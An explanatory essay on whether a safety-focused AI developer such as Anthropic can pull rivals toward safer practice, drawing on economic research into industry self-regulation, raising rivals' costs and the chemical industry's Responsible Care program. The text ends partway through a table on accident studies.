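# Can a safety-minded market leader shift industry norms? Evidence from self-regulation

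## What is the argument that a safety-minded leader can change its industry?

Industry self-regulation means that companies set rules for their own conduct, alone or through an association, without being legally required to. Chemical manufacturers have done this since the 1980s through a program called Responsible Care, and nuclear plant operators send teams to inspect one another's reactors. Economists and management scholars have studied such programs for decades, mostly to find out whether joining one makes a company behave better.

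Laws on the most capable AI models are few and recent. Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of the Claude models, justifies its existence partly by the effect it expects to have on other developers. Its founders, who left the rival developer OpenAI to start it, think that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They build it anyway, partly because they believe a careful company can pull its industry toward safer practice if it also succeeds commercially. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety.

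### The argument in its proponents' words

Anthropic's early account of its strategy, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), put little weight on influencing other companies. It justified building large models mainly by the research they allow, since some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. That argument does not depend on Anthropic having any effect on its rivals.

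In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei argued that a company has to find a way to compete, and in some cases to lead, while still doing things safely. If it can, "the gravitational pull you exert is so great" that others have an incentive to do the same. The pull works through regulation, people's choices about where to work, and sometimes customers. The founders compared safety features to seat belts, which one manufacturer builds and others are free to copy. On this view, a company that refuses to build the technology can't show whether it can be built safely.

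Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three ways the pull works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which presses rivals to adopt the same practices. Public analyses of risk improve outside oversight. On recruiting, he says he asks candidates who accept a job because of some practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice. This is his own testimony, he has a strong motive to believe it, and he names neither the companies nor the practices. He adds that the race to the top also works for a company that is not in the lead, but less powerfully. The case for competing at the frontier depends heavily on the size of that difference, which he does not estimate.

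Anthropic put the idea into practice in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was a frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on how it will test for and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. It consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) set out four mechanisms it had hoped to start:

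- Inside the company, safeguards would become a condition of training and launching models, so staff would develop them faster.
- Other AI companies would introduce similar policies, which might in time become voluntary industry standards or inform laws.
- When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well.
- By the time models reached the highest thresholds, where one company could not provide adequate safeguards alone, governments would see the danger and help to coordinate.

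Anthropic credited the policy with strengthening its own safeguards and encouraging rival companies to adopt similar frameworks, but found that the thresholds produced little agreement about risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case to make to others because it was unsure how risky its own models were.

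This argument rests on a premise about what would happen without Anthropic. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its position "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, adds that commercial success gives the company a greater effect on policy and industry norms. Someone who doubts that powerful AI is coming regardless, or that it would come as fast without Anthropic, has reason to reject the bet before considering whether the company can influence its industry.

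### Five links, each of which can fail

The argument breaks into five claims, and a different body of evidence bears on each.

1. The leader adopts a practice that costs it something. A practice that costs nothing could spread without a leader, and outsiders learn little about a company's priorities from a cheap gesture. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei listed nine costly decisions when a critic challenged him in October 2026. In one of them, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, after it had strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this probably cost much of a lead of several months. Companies in other industries that moved first on safety or the environment offer a comparison.

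2. Rivals adopt the practice. They may see the cost and no reward. They may also adopt it for reasons that have nothing to do with the leader: Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that shared regulatory pressure could explain why rival developers' safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's. The evidence here comes from first movers, from standards bodies and from the spread of those frameworks since 2023.

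3. Adoption changes what rivals do. A company can publish a policy and carry on as before. Responsible Care, nuclear inspection and voluntary environmental codes bear most closely on this, because researchers have been able to set members' promises beside records of their conduct.

4. Governments draw on the practice. Anthropic believes that voluntary frameworks helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI, all of which ask developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, doubts that the company's support decided much in California, and suspects that SB 53 would have succeeded either way. Research on whether voluntary programs hasten laws or put them off speaks to the general question.

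5. The leader keeps to the practice when it becomes more expensive. If it retreats, rivals lose a reason to hold on. Anthropic's own record is the main evidence for AI, including the 2026 revision in which it restructured its policy.

A leader's safety practice may raise the floor, which is the standard met by the least careful companies in an industry, through either law or imitation. A law can bind companies that never copied the practice. Imitation can work without a law, but only if the imitators change their conduct. Either way, the leader has to take the costly step and usually stay with it long enough for others to respond.

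### What "influence" can mean

In Amodei's recruiting story, the leader sets an example by acting alone, and others follow if somebody they care about notices and rewards the difference. The leader doesn't need its rivals to agree to anything, but it also has no way to check on them.

A leading position can be a handicap in organizing a collective program, in which companies accept common rules and perhaps common inspection. In the conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one founder recalled discussing an early version of the scaling policy with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in late 2022. They first considered a single cap on how far to scale up models, then replaced it with a series of thresholds. They also concluded that the idea should come from a third party, because other companies would be less likely to adopt a policy from a competitor. Christiano then designed the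 policy, and Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his.

The third way a leader can influence its industry is by shaping law. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, and in 2026 it drafted federal legislation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see its proposals written as a bill and that it had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices.

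A frontier position probably matters most for this last kind, since legislators have more reason to listen to a company that builds the systems in question. Leicht regards frontier performance as necessary for keeping a say in policy discussions, and thinks that Anthropic's support can give a bill useful political cover from within the industry. But Leicht also thinks that a company campaigning for a law has an incentive to publish its most alarming findings, so sceptics discount whatever it publishes, even if it exaggerates nothing. Anthropic could then lose some of its authority as a source of evidence about risk, which was one way it hoped to persuade others.

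### The main objections

A leader also speeds up the race, and Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" between this and the influence over others that a company gains by leading. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning that year, thinks the acceleration is the larger effect. Zarkesh describes several ways Anthropic has sped up the race. It advances the frontier itself, Chinese developers gain from its models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and its progress pushes OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that can improve itself.

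The critics accept that Anthropic has influence. Zarkesh credits it with important precedents for safety and transparency. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for policy influence and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because Anthropic competes, compared with how much safer they are when they do. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and the record of other industries helps less on this question than on others, because a careful chemical company that wins customers does not usually make its rivals' plants more dangerous.

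So8res (2026) makes a moral version of the objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Anyone who justifies building a technology that threatens everyone's life by saying competitors would do it less safely takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary. On this view, good practice inside one company is not enough.

Another worry is that the leader will give in to commercial pressure before it changes the industry. Zarkesh describes how this can happen among sincere people. Staff who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise that keeps it ahead easier to justify. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress toward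 self-improving AI as desirable. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow the industry down.

In the same letter, Zarkesh also gives evidence on the other side, listing recent sacrifices that include admitting outside evaluators and delaying the company's next large training run. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. Zarkesh was troubled by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked the company falling behind. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can make many real sacrifices without making a decision that carries that risk.

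The last objection is that legislators may feel less need to act when an industry regulates itself, which scholars call the preemption of regulation. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, given that outside rules are what change the incentives in a market. Anthropic has campaigned for binding rules, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to avoid them. But the content of those rules still matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company's leaked federal bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have overridden. Overriding state law is federal preemption, which is different from voluntary action weakening the demand for a law, but it too could leave minimum standards lower than before.

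### Why a race to the top needs a legal floor

Competition to look safe influences companies whose recruits, customers or investors care about safety. Other developers can ignore it. In many industries that would be tolerable, since most of the benefit comes from the companies that do improve. But if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, improving the average company's safety is not enough, and somebody has to be able to stop the worst performer.

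Amodei accepts much of this. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he hoped that the scaling policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that transparency laws are no longer sufficient and proposes a system modelled on aviation safety. Qualified third parties would test models above a certain threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. The strongest form of the argument is therefore that voluntary leadership can help bring about such a law and show what it might contain.

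### How voluntary programs go wrong

Economists have names for the ways a voluntary program can fail when no minimum standard is enforced. Restaurants in a town are self-regulating if they agree to inspect their own kitchens every month and put a sticker in the window, though no law requires it. A restaurant that skips the inspections but still gets the extra visitors drawn by the town's good reputation is free riding.

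Adverse selection occurs if the dirtiest kitchens are the most eager to join, because the sticker is worth most to an owner with a poor reputation. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once something shields you from the consequences. For example, an owner who scrubbed the kitchen while diners were suspicious scrubs less once the sticker reassures them. Symbolic adoption occurs if an owner ticks every box on the checklist but doesn't change how the kitchen is cleaned.

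These problems need different remedies. An entry test can keep out a dirty kitchen, but the association needs repeat inspections and the power to expel members to deal with an owner who slackens a year later. Without them, the sticker protects members from criticism or regulation even when they have not improved. An AI company could gain the same protection from a safety framework that never changes a decision about a model.

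### Why comparing members with non-members misleads

A researcher might test the sticker by comparing hygiene violations in member restaurants with those in other restaurants. But owners chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. The comparison would overstate the program's effect if cleaner restaurants were more likely to join, and it can make a helpful program look useless or even harmful if dirtier ones were. The studies of voluntary programs use several methods to address this problem.

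Matching compares each member with a non-member that is similar in ways the researcher can measure, such as size, age and past violations. It cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as an owner's pride in the kitchen.

An instrumental variable changes the chance of joining but affects the outcome in no other way. If the organizer happened to invite nearby restaurants first, distance from the organizer's home might work as an instrument, and the researcher would use only the differences in membership caused by distance. The method fails if distance is related to the outcome for another reason, for instance because the organizer lives in a richer district with newer kitchens.

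Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups change over time. If a program's members go from ten violations a year to six, while non-members go from eight to five, members improved by four and non-members by three, so the program's estimated effect is one fewer violation a year. The estimate is sound only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program.

These comparisons can also understate a leader's influence on other firms. If the stickers shame non-members into cleaning up, the program has raised minimum standards in the industry, as its founders wanted. But a researcher who uses those non-members as the baseline will subtract their improvement from the program's estimated effect, and may conclude that it did very little.

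## Why would competitors follow a leader?

A company that adopts a costly safeguard alone is easier to undercut, so its example can improve the industry only if rivals have a reason to accept the same cost. Research on other industries suggests four reasons. Rivals may see from the leader's experience that the practice works and is affordable. Customers, staff, insurers or investors may reward companies that adopt it. Companies may fear that an accident at one of them would discredit them all. Finally, a government may require the practice of every company, and the leader has a commercial motive to press for such a rule if it costs rivals enough.

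### Proof that a practice is affordable

A company that uses a safeguard every day has shown that the safeguard works and roughly what it costs. Thomas Lyon, an economist writing in the magazine Regulation (2003), argued that politicians may find this more credible than any lobbying. If one company meets a standard by choice, politicians can expect the others to meet it at modest expense. Lyon thinks DuPont sent such a signal when it volunteered to stop making chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

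Rivals are harder to persuade. A demonstration changes their minds only if they didn't already know the practice was feasible and their own costs resemble the leader's. Even then, they may not act. Lyon describes a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical to cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37%, saving the company $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to try similar projects, and none accepted. They may have doubted the savings or disliked the idea of environmentalists in their plants.

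### Pressure from people a company depends on

Outsiders can reward a careful company only if they can judge how careful it is and tell it apart from its competitors. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that when outsiders can do both, each company has its own reason to improve and the industry needs no joint program. When they can do neither, their pressure falls almost at random, often on the largest and most visible company. A company that publishes detailed information about itself may then attract criticism that rivals that disclose less avoid.

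Customers, insurers, investors and staff also need to care about the particular harm. Someone who buys an AI model for office work has good reason to want reliable answers, but bears little of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon. An insurer can charge careless companies more if it can estimate their likely losses, which is difficult for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Investors will press for a safeguard if they expect it to protect profits. Skilled staff may be the most promising group for AI, since they can see a company's practices from the inside and several companies want to hire them. Amodei's recruiting story is consistent with this.

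### Shared reputation

In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and other chemical companies' shares fell along with Union Carbide's. Companies in an industry share a reputation when outsiders judge all of them by the failures of any one. The leader then has a selfish reason to help rivals become safer, and the rivals have a reason to cooperate.

Companies can free ride on one another's efforts. As Lenox points out, antitrust law rules out most ways of punishing a company that stays outside a voluntary program. Members can expel one another, but expulsion doesn't threaten a company that never joined.

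A leader can't rely fully on both reputation and outside pressure to get competitors to follow. When customers can tell companies apart, they reward the safer one, but an accident at one company also does less harm to the others. A developer that persuades the public it is more careful than its rivals therefore has less to fear from a careless one, and less reason to help it.

### Why a very large company may pay alone

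A collective good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, including those who did not pay for it. Suppose a better method of testing AI models would be worth 100 to the industry as a whole and cost 30 to develop. If there are ten equal companies, each gains 10, so none will pay for it alone. But a company with 40% of the industry's stake gains 40, so it profits even if it pays the full 30.

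The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about groups of every kind. Once the member with the most to gain has bought as much of a shared good as it wants, the others receive the same amount free and have no reason to add to it. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) calls this an "exploitation of the great by the small". It may explain why a dominant company would invest in safety research or shared tests without expecting anyone to join in. But the company's investment gives rivals no reason to follow, and if anything lets them do less.

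The large company also stops improving the test too soon. If an improvement would cost 10 and be worth another 20 to the industry, the company, with its 40% stake, would gain only 8, so it would not pay for it. Companies can sometimes solve this by bargaining, which Olson thought feasible when they are few and each notices what the others do. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is better placed to bargain than an industry of hundreds of firms.

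Some collective goods require more than one company to provide them. One company can pay for a testing method that everyone uses, but it can't ensure a good safety record for the industry if another company could still cause an accident.

### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, set out the general idea as an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a company tries to drive out rivals by reducing their revenue. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, applied it to companies that develop cleaner technology. Puller's model has four steps:

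1. A regulator sets a standard that every firm will have to meet, such as a 10% cut in emissions per gallon of fuel. Compliance may still be too expensive to be worthwhile.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on making compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator sees what the firms have achieved and raises or lowers the standard to whatever now seems best for society.
4. The firms compete for customers, with costs that depend on the final standard and on their own technology.

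A firm that finds a cheaper way to meet a standard may prompt the regulator to tighten it. The tighter standard raises the firm's own costs, which gives it a reason to hold back innovation. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But competitors must also meet the tighter standard and may have to spend more to do so, which gives the firm a reason to innovate. Whirlpool seems to have acted on this second incentive when it designed efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules.

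Puller solved the model numerically to see which incentive was stronger. A monopolist has no rival to burden, so it did not innovate. The regulator then required only a 77% cut in pollution per unit, when the best achievable outcome was 93%. With two equal firms, the regulator required 97%, close to the best achievable 99%. Neither firm could safely avoid innovating, because the other might innovate and leave it with the costs.

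The oil company Unocal demonstrated a real improvement in gasoline and also arranged to profit from its rivals' obligation to copy it. In 1991 it showed California's air regulator research on making gasoline burn more cleanly at relatively low cost. The regulator adopted standards that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but had not disclosed. Unocal announced the patent in 1995, and courts ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

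### A worked example

Puller gives a formula for the profit of one of two firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to produce:

profit = (a − 2cᵢ + cⱼ)² / 9b

Here cᵢ is the firm's own cost per unit, cⱼ is its rival's, a is the highest price any customer would pay, and b is how much the price falls for each extra unit sold. Because the firm's own cost is multiplied by 2, an increase in it hurts the firm more than an equal increase in its rival's cost helps.

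Suppose a is 100, b is 1 and both firms have unit costs of 40. Each earns (100 − 80 + 40)² / 9, which is 400. The leader then adopts a safeguard that costs it 2 per unit.

| Situation | Leader's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Leader earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 40 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Leader acts alone | 42 | 40 | 348 | 427 |
| Rule that costs the rival 8 | 42 | 48 | 455 | 235 |
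| Rule that costs the rival 3 | 42 | 43 | 387 | 348 |

Adopting the safeguard alone lowers the leader's profit by 52 and raises the rival's by 27. The leader's sales fall from 20 units to 18.7 and the rival's rise from 20 to 20.7, so the rival gains about half the sales the leader loses. If the rival followed voluntarily at a cost of 8 per unit, its profit would drop from 427 to 235. To make up for that loss, the safeguard would have to bring the rival benefits worth at least 192 from customers, staff and investors.

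Adopting the safeguard alone lowers the leader's earnings by 52. If a government rule then makes the rival comply at a cost of 8, the leader earns 455, which is 107 more than if it were still the only adopter. Adopting first is therefore profitable only if the leader thinks the chance of the rule is above 52/107, or about 49%.

That calculation assumes that no rule would come unless the leader acted. If one might come anyway, the leader could wait, earn 400 in the meantime and comply when it had to. If the chance of a rule without the leader's example were 30%, waiting would be worth about 417 on average, and going first would pay only if it raised the chance to about 64%. So the leader has to influence what the government does, not just predict a law correctly. This is why it matters whether California's SB 53 would have succeeded without Anthropic's support, as Leicht suspects it would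 have.

### When does the leader gain from the rule?

Suppose a rule adds x to the leader's unit cost and y to the rival's. The expression in brackets changes from a − 2cᵢ + cⱼ to a − 2(cᵢ + x) + (cⱼ + y), a difference of y − 2x. So the leader earns more than it would with no safeguards only if the rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as the leader's. In the example, the leader earns the same as it would with no safeguards when the rule adds 4 to the rival's unit cost.

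If both firms could comply at a cost of 2, a rule would leave each with 374 instead of 400. Two equally capable firms would therefore both prefer that nobody show the regulator how cheap the safeguard is, which is the simplest form of the ratchet effect.

Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, derives the same condition from a model of companies lobbying over climate policy, and extends it to competitors that the rule does not cover. If two domestic firms and one foreign firm sell in the same market, the leader gains only if the rule raises its domestic rival's cost by more than three times as much as its own. With a second foreign firm, the threshold rises to four times, and the leader in the worked example would gain nothing even from a rule that raised its rival's cost by 8. An American AI developer that faces strong foreign competitors therefore has a weaker commercial motive to support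 an American rule, unless the rule also covers foreign models sold in the country.

A very large advantage can also defeat the leader's purpose. In Puller's simulations, when the second firm's compliance costs were moderately higher, the regulator eased the standard to keep the market competitive, and the leader had almost no reason to innovate further. When the cost gap was larger, the regulator set a very strict standard, and the second firm left the market. When the gap was larger still, the regulator gave up on regulating.

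### What happens if the leader shares its know-how?

Suppose the leader publishes its methods, cutting the rival's compliance cost from 8 to 3. The rule would then reduce the rival's earnings by 79 instead of 192 and raise customers' prices by less, so the rival would have less reason to fight it and it would be easier to pass. The lower cost also makes voluntary imitation more likely. But the leader would earn 387 under the rule, less than the 400 it earned before anyone had a safeguard, so it would no longer have a commercial reason to want the rule.

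In Puller's simulations, when 40% of each firm's technology leaked to the other, both firms innovated half as much as when none leaked. At 80%, neither firm innovated, and the required cut in pollution fell from 97% to 90%. Kennard finds that helping the weaker firm adjust can produce a laxer rule, because the stronger firm then lobbies less hard for a strict one.

A leader that will keep its safeguard whatever happens is an exception. It earns 387 under the rule and 348 by acting alone, so it still gains from the rule. A leader's commercial interest in the rule therefore depends on whether abandoning the safeguard is a real option.

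This is a problem for Amodei's account of the race to the top, in which rivals adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. The more useful those publications are, the less Anthropic can expect to profit from a rule that requires the techniques. A company that publishes its techniques and still campaigns for the rule is harder to accuse of seeking an advantage, though other factors, such as its size, may make it easier for the company to comply than for its rivals.

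### Do companies lobby this way?

Kennard tested the idea on a 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions, which passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, which relied on a coal-burning utility, opposed it and threatened to move to Mexico. Kennard used data on publicly traded American companies and estimated the costs to each company's competitors from the share of those competitors located in places that depended on coal power or had coal reserves. A company whose competitors were one standard deviation above average on this measure was about 70% more likely than the typical company to lobby for the bill. The company's own location in a coal-dependent area made little difference. These are correlations, and location is a rough guide to costs,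 but they fit the claim that companies care about how a rule affects them relative to their competitors.

Large and small companies also differ over rules with a fixed cost, such as testing or paperwork that costs about the same however much a company sells. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) used machine learning to classify companies' positions in more than 20,000 American lobbying reports. Companies at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than those at the 25th percentile, after an adjustment for how much capital they used. The link was stronger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. It held when Macedoni and Weinberger accounted for other reasons a large company might support regulation, including a wish to shape the rules or look responsible.

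They attribute this to fixed costs pushing the least profitable firms out of the market. In the worked example, a firm that earns 400 when competing with an equal rival would earn 900 if the rival closed. A tax of the same amount on every unit sold does not benefit the leader in this way, because it fails the "more than twice" condition.

Much of the cost of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is fixed, since a developer can test a model once whether a thousand or a billion people use it. Large developers may therefore gain from testing requirements even if they have published all their methods. These requirements could raise the industry's minimum safety standard by driving small developers, including some careful ones, out of the market.

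### What the model leaves out

Puller assumes that everyone knows how much harm the product does and that spending on research brings predictable results, so the regulator only has to weigh known costs against known benefits. Frontier AI is far from meeting these conditions. Anthropic could not establish how dangerous its own models were, and a government that doubts the harm may refuse a rule even when the leader has shown that compliance is cheap. Evidence of risk may then do more than evidence of low cost to bring about a rule.

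The firms in the model care only about profit. A leader that wants the safeguard for its own sake might accept the loss of 52 even if it thought a rule unlikely, and might share its know-how for the same reason. Lenox doubts that such motives last, because shareholders can replace managers who sacrifice profit and cheaper competitors can take the company's customers. He allows that the owners of a closely held company may accept lower returns. That exception is harder to rely on once a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in 2026.

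The size of the required advantage also depends on how firms compete. If the two firms sold identical products and competed on price, the firm with lower costs would win every customer. The leader would gain from any rule that raised the rival's costs by more than the leader's, without the factor of two. The leader would also lose all its sales if it adopted the safeguard alone.

A race in which being first matters most is different, because a safeguard hurts a company mainly by delaying it. Suppose the first company to build some system wins a prize worth 800, the other gets nothing, and each has an even chance. Both expect 400, as in the worked example. If a safeguard delays the leader enough to cut its chance to 30%, the leader expects 240 and the rival 560. The leader's loss of 160 is much larger than the 52 it lost in an ordinary market. A rule that slowed both companies equally would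 restore the leader's even chance without needing to burden the rival more. But the rule has to take effect before the race ends, because a leader that has already lost cannot recover the prize.

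## Did the chemical industry's Responsible Care program change its members' conduct?

Responsible Care began in Canada, where a few large chemical companies found that they could not repair their reputations alone. When Dow Canada measured public opinion in the early 1980s, it found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had views about Dow itself, while people farther away judged Dow by what they thought of the chemical industry. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the program to this finding. The wider public would not notice how well Dow ran its plants unless its competitors improved too.

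The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association adopted a nonbinding, one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. A dozen companies signed it publicly in 1983, but several others held back because their lawyers feared a judge might hold a company to the statement after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal leak, the association made signing a condition of membership. It later turned the statement into six codes of practice with 152 elements, which new members had three years to put in place.

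Moffet and colleagues mostly credit the chief executives of the largest companies, who pushed their peers to accept the program. The association hoped to win back public trust and head off stricter laws. Chief executives met in regional groups every quarter and had to report their companies' progress to one another. Large companies also helped smaller ones install emission controls, despite some unease about assisting competitors. A safety-minded AI company hopes to influence its industry in much the same way.

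The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Union Carbide's chief executive, Robert Kennedy, said Bhopal did more than anything else to put the industry on the path to Responsible Care (Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008). David Buzzelli, who had run Dow Canada and later became a vice president of Dow Chemical, said that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

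### Codes without targets or penalties

The American program also had six codes, with more than 100 practices in areas such as plant safety, emergency planning and chemical transport. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes required procedures but not specific results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce them. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper.

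Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require an outsider to check these reports. It could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the program's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

A program like this could still work, because executives may try harder to avoid admitting failure to their peers, engineers can learn from other companies' plants, and staff may come to see pollution as their responsibility. But according to Moffet and colleagues, the American association found in a 1995 survey that 35% of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a communications manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company,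 said the company believed in the program's goals but could not give specifics about its compliance. She may not have known the details, but the reporter had no independent audit to consult.

### Did members cut their pollution?

The Canadian association reported that its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues note that government reporting rules, legal limits on some chemicals and a separate voluntary program also pushed members to cut emissions. Without a comparison with non-members, the figure can't show how much Responsible Care contributed.

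King and Lenox made that comparison for the United States using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which plants have had to report their toxic chemical releases since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

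Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants. Companies were more likely to belong if they were large, well known or focused on chemicals. Such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, which fits Olson's argument that the largest beneficiaries will provide a shared good. Members also tended to pollute more than similar nonmembers and to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

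Most of these companies did not join for the sake of the program, so this pattern may not reflect adverse selection. In data that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later compiled, 89% of the observations of members' plants came from companies that had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. By attaching the program to an existing association, its founders brought in many of the heaviest polluters from the start, which gave them a chance to improve the conduct of the industry's worst performers.

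King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care improved its members' conduct. From 1990 to 1996, members' emissions, measured against what their size and branch of the industry predicted, improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was small (0.045 a year, compared with a standard deviation of 0.8 in companies' relative emissions) but statistically significant.

The estimated effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox added firm fixed effects, which remove all lasting differences between companies. This test compares each company only with itself, so the estimate depends on the few companies that joined or left the program during those years. It was larger, at 0.070 a year, but much less precise. The result is therefore weak evidence that membership made companies worse and somewhat better evidence that it did not make them cleaner.

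Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and much of the change came from companies outside the program. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew public attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, the large companies raised standards among their rivals by making it uncomfortable to stay outside the program, while their fellow members improved only slightly faster than before.

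The explanation that outsiders shifted their pressure onto non-members is hard to confirm. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, and non-members, whose plants were smaller on average, may have responded differently to the new rules. If outsiders had shifted their pressure, members' share prices should have fallen less than non-members' after an accident elsewhere in the industry. Barnett and King looked for this difference and did not find it.

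### A stricter test of the effect on pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using instrumental variables to account for companies' choice of whether to join. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, describes one of the instruments. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. If the program works, plants like the one in Louisiana should become cleaner than similar plants outside the program.

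Plants owned by Responsible Care members released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution from all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of reductions.

The method assumes that Dow's engineers don't apply in Louisiana what they learn in New Jersey. They may well do so, but that would make the Louisiana plant cleaner and the program look better than it was, so it can't explain the result. A more serious worry is that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also predicted whether a company took part from whether it belonged to the trade association before 1989. Companies that had long belonged to a lobbying group may have had other reasons to cut pollution more slowly.

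The size of the increase also depends on the analysis. In the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, the average effect on air pollution per employee was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Neither version showed a meaningful reduction. The evidence that the program failed to cut pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that membership tended to increase pollution most at plants that had been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest plants improved. They estimated that if the 884 plants outside the program in 1999 had joined, pollution per employee would have clearly risen at 377 of them and clearly fallen at 17. The dirtiest plants may have had the most to learn from other members. Cleaner plants may have treated membership as a substitute for further improvement (moral hazard), or regulators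 may have watched members less closely. The study could not separate these causes.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which companies had to report by law.

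| | Pollution | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Plants studied, 1988–2001 | 3,278 | 2,963 |
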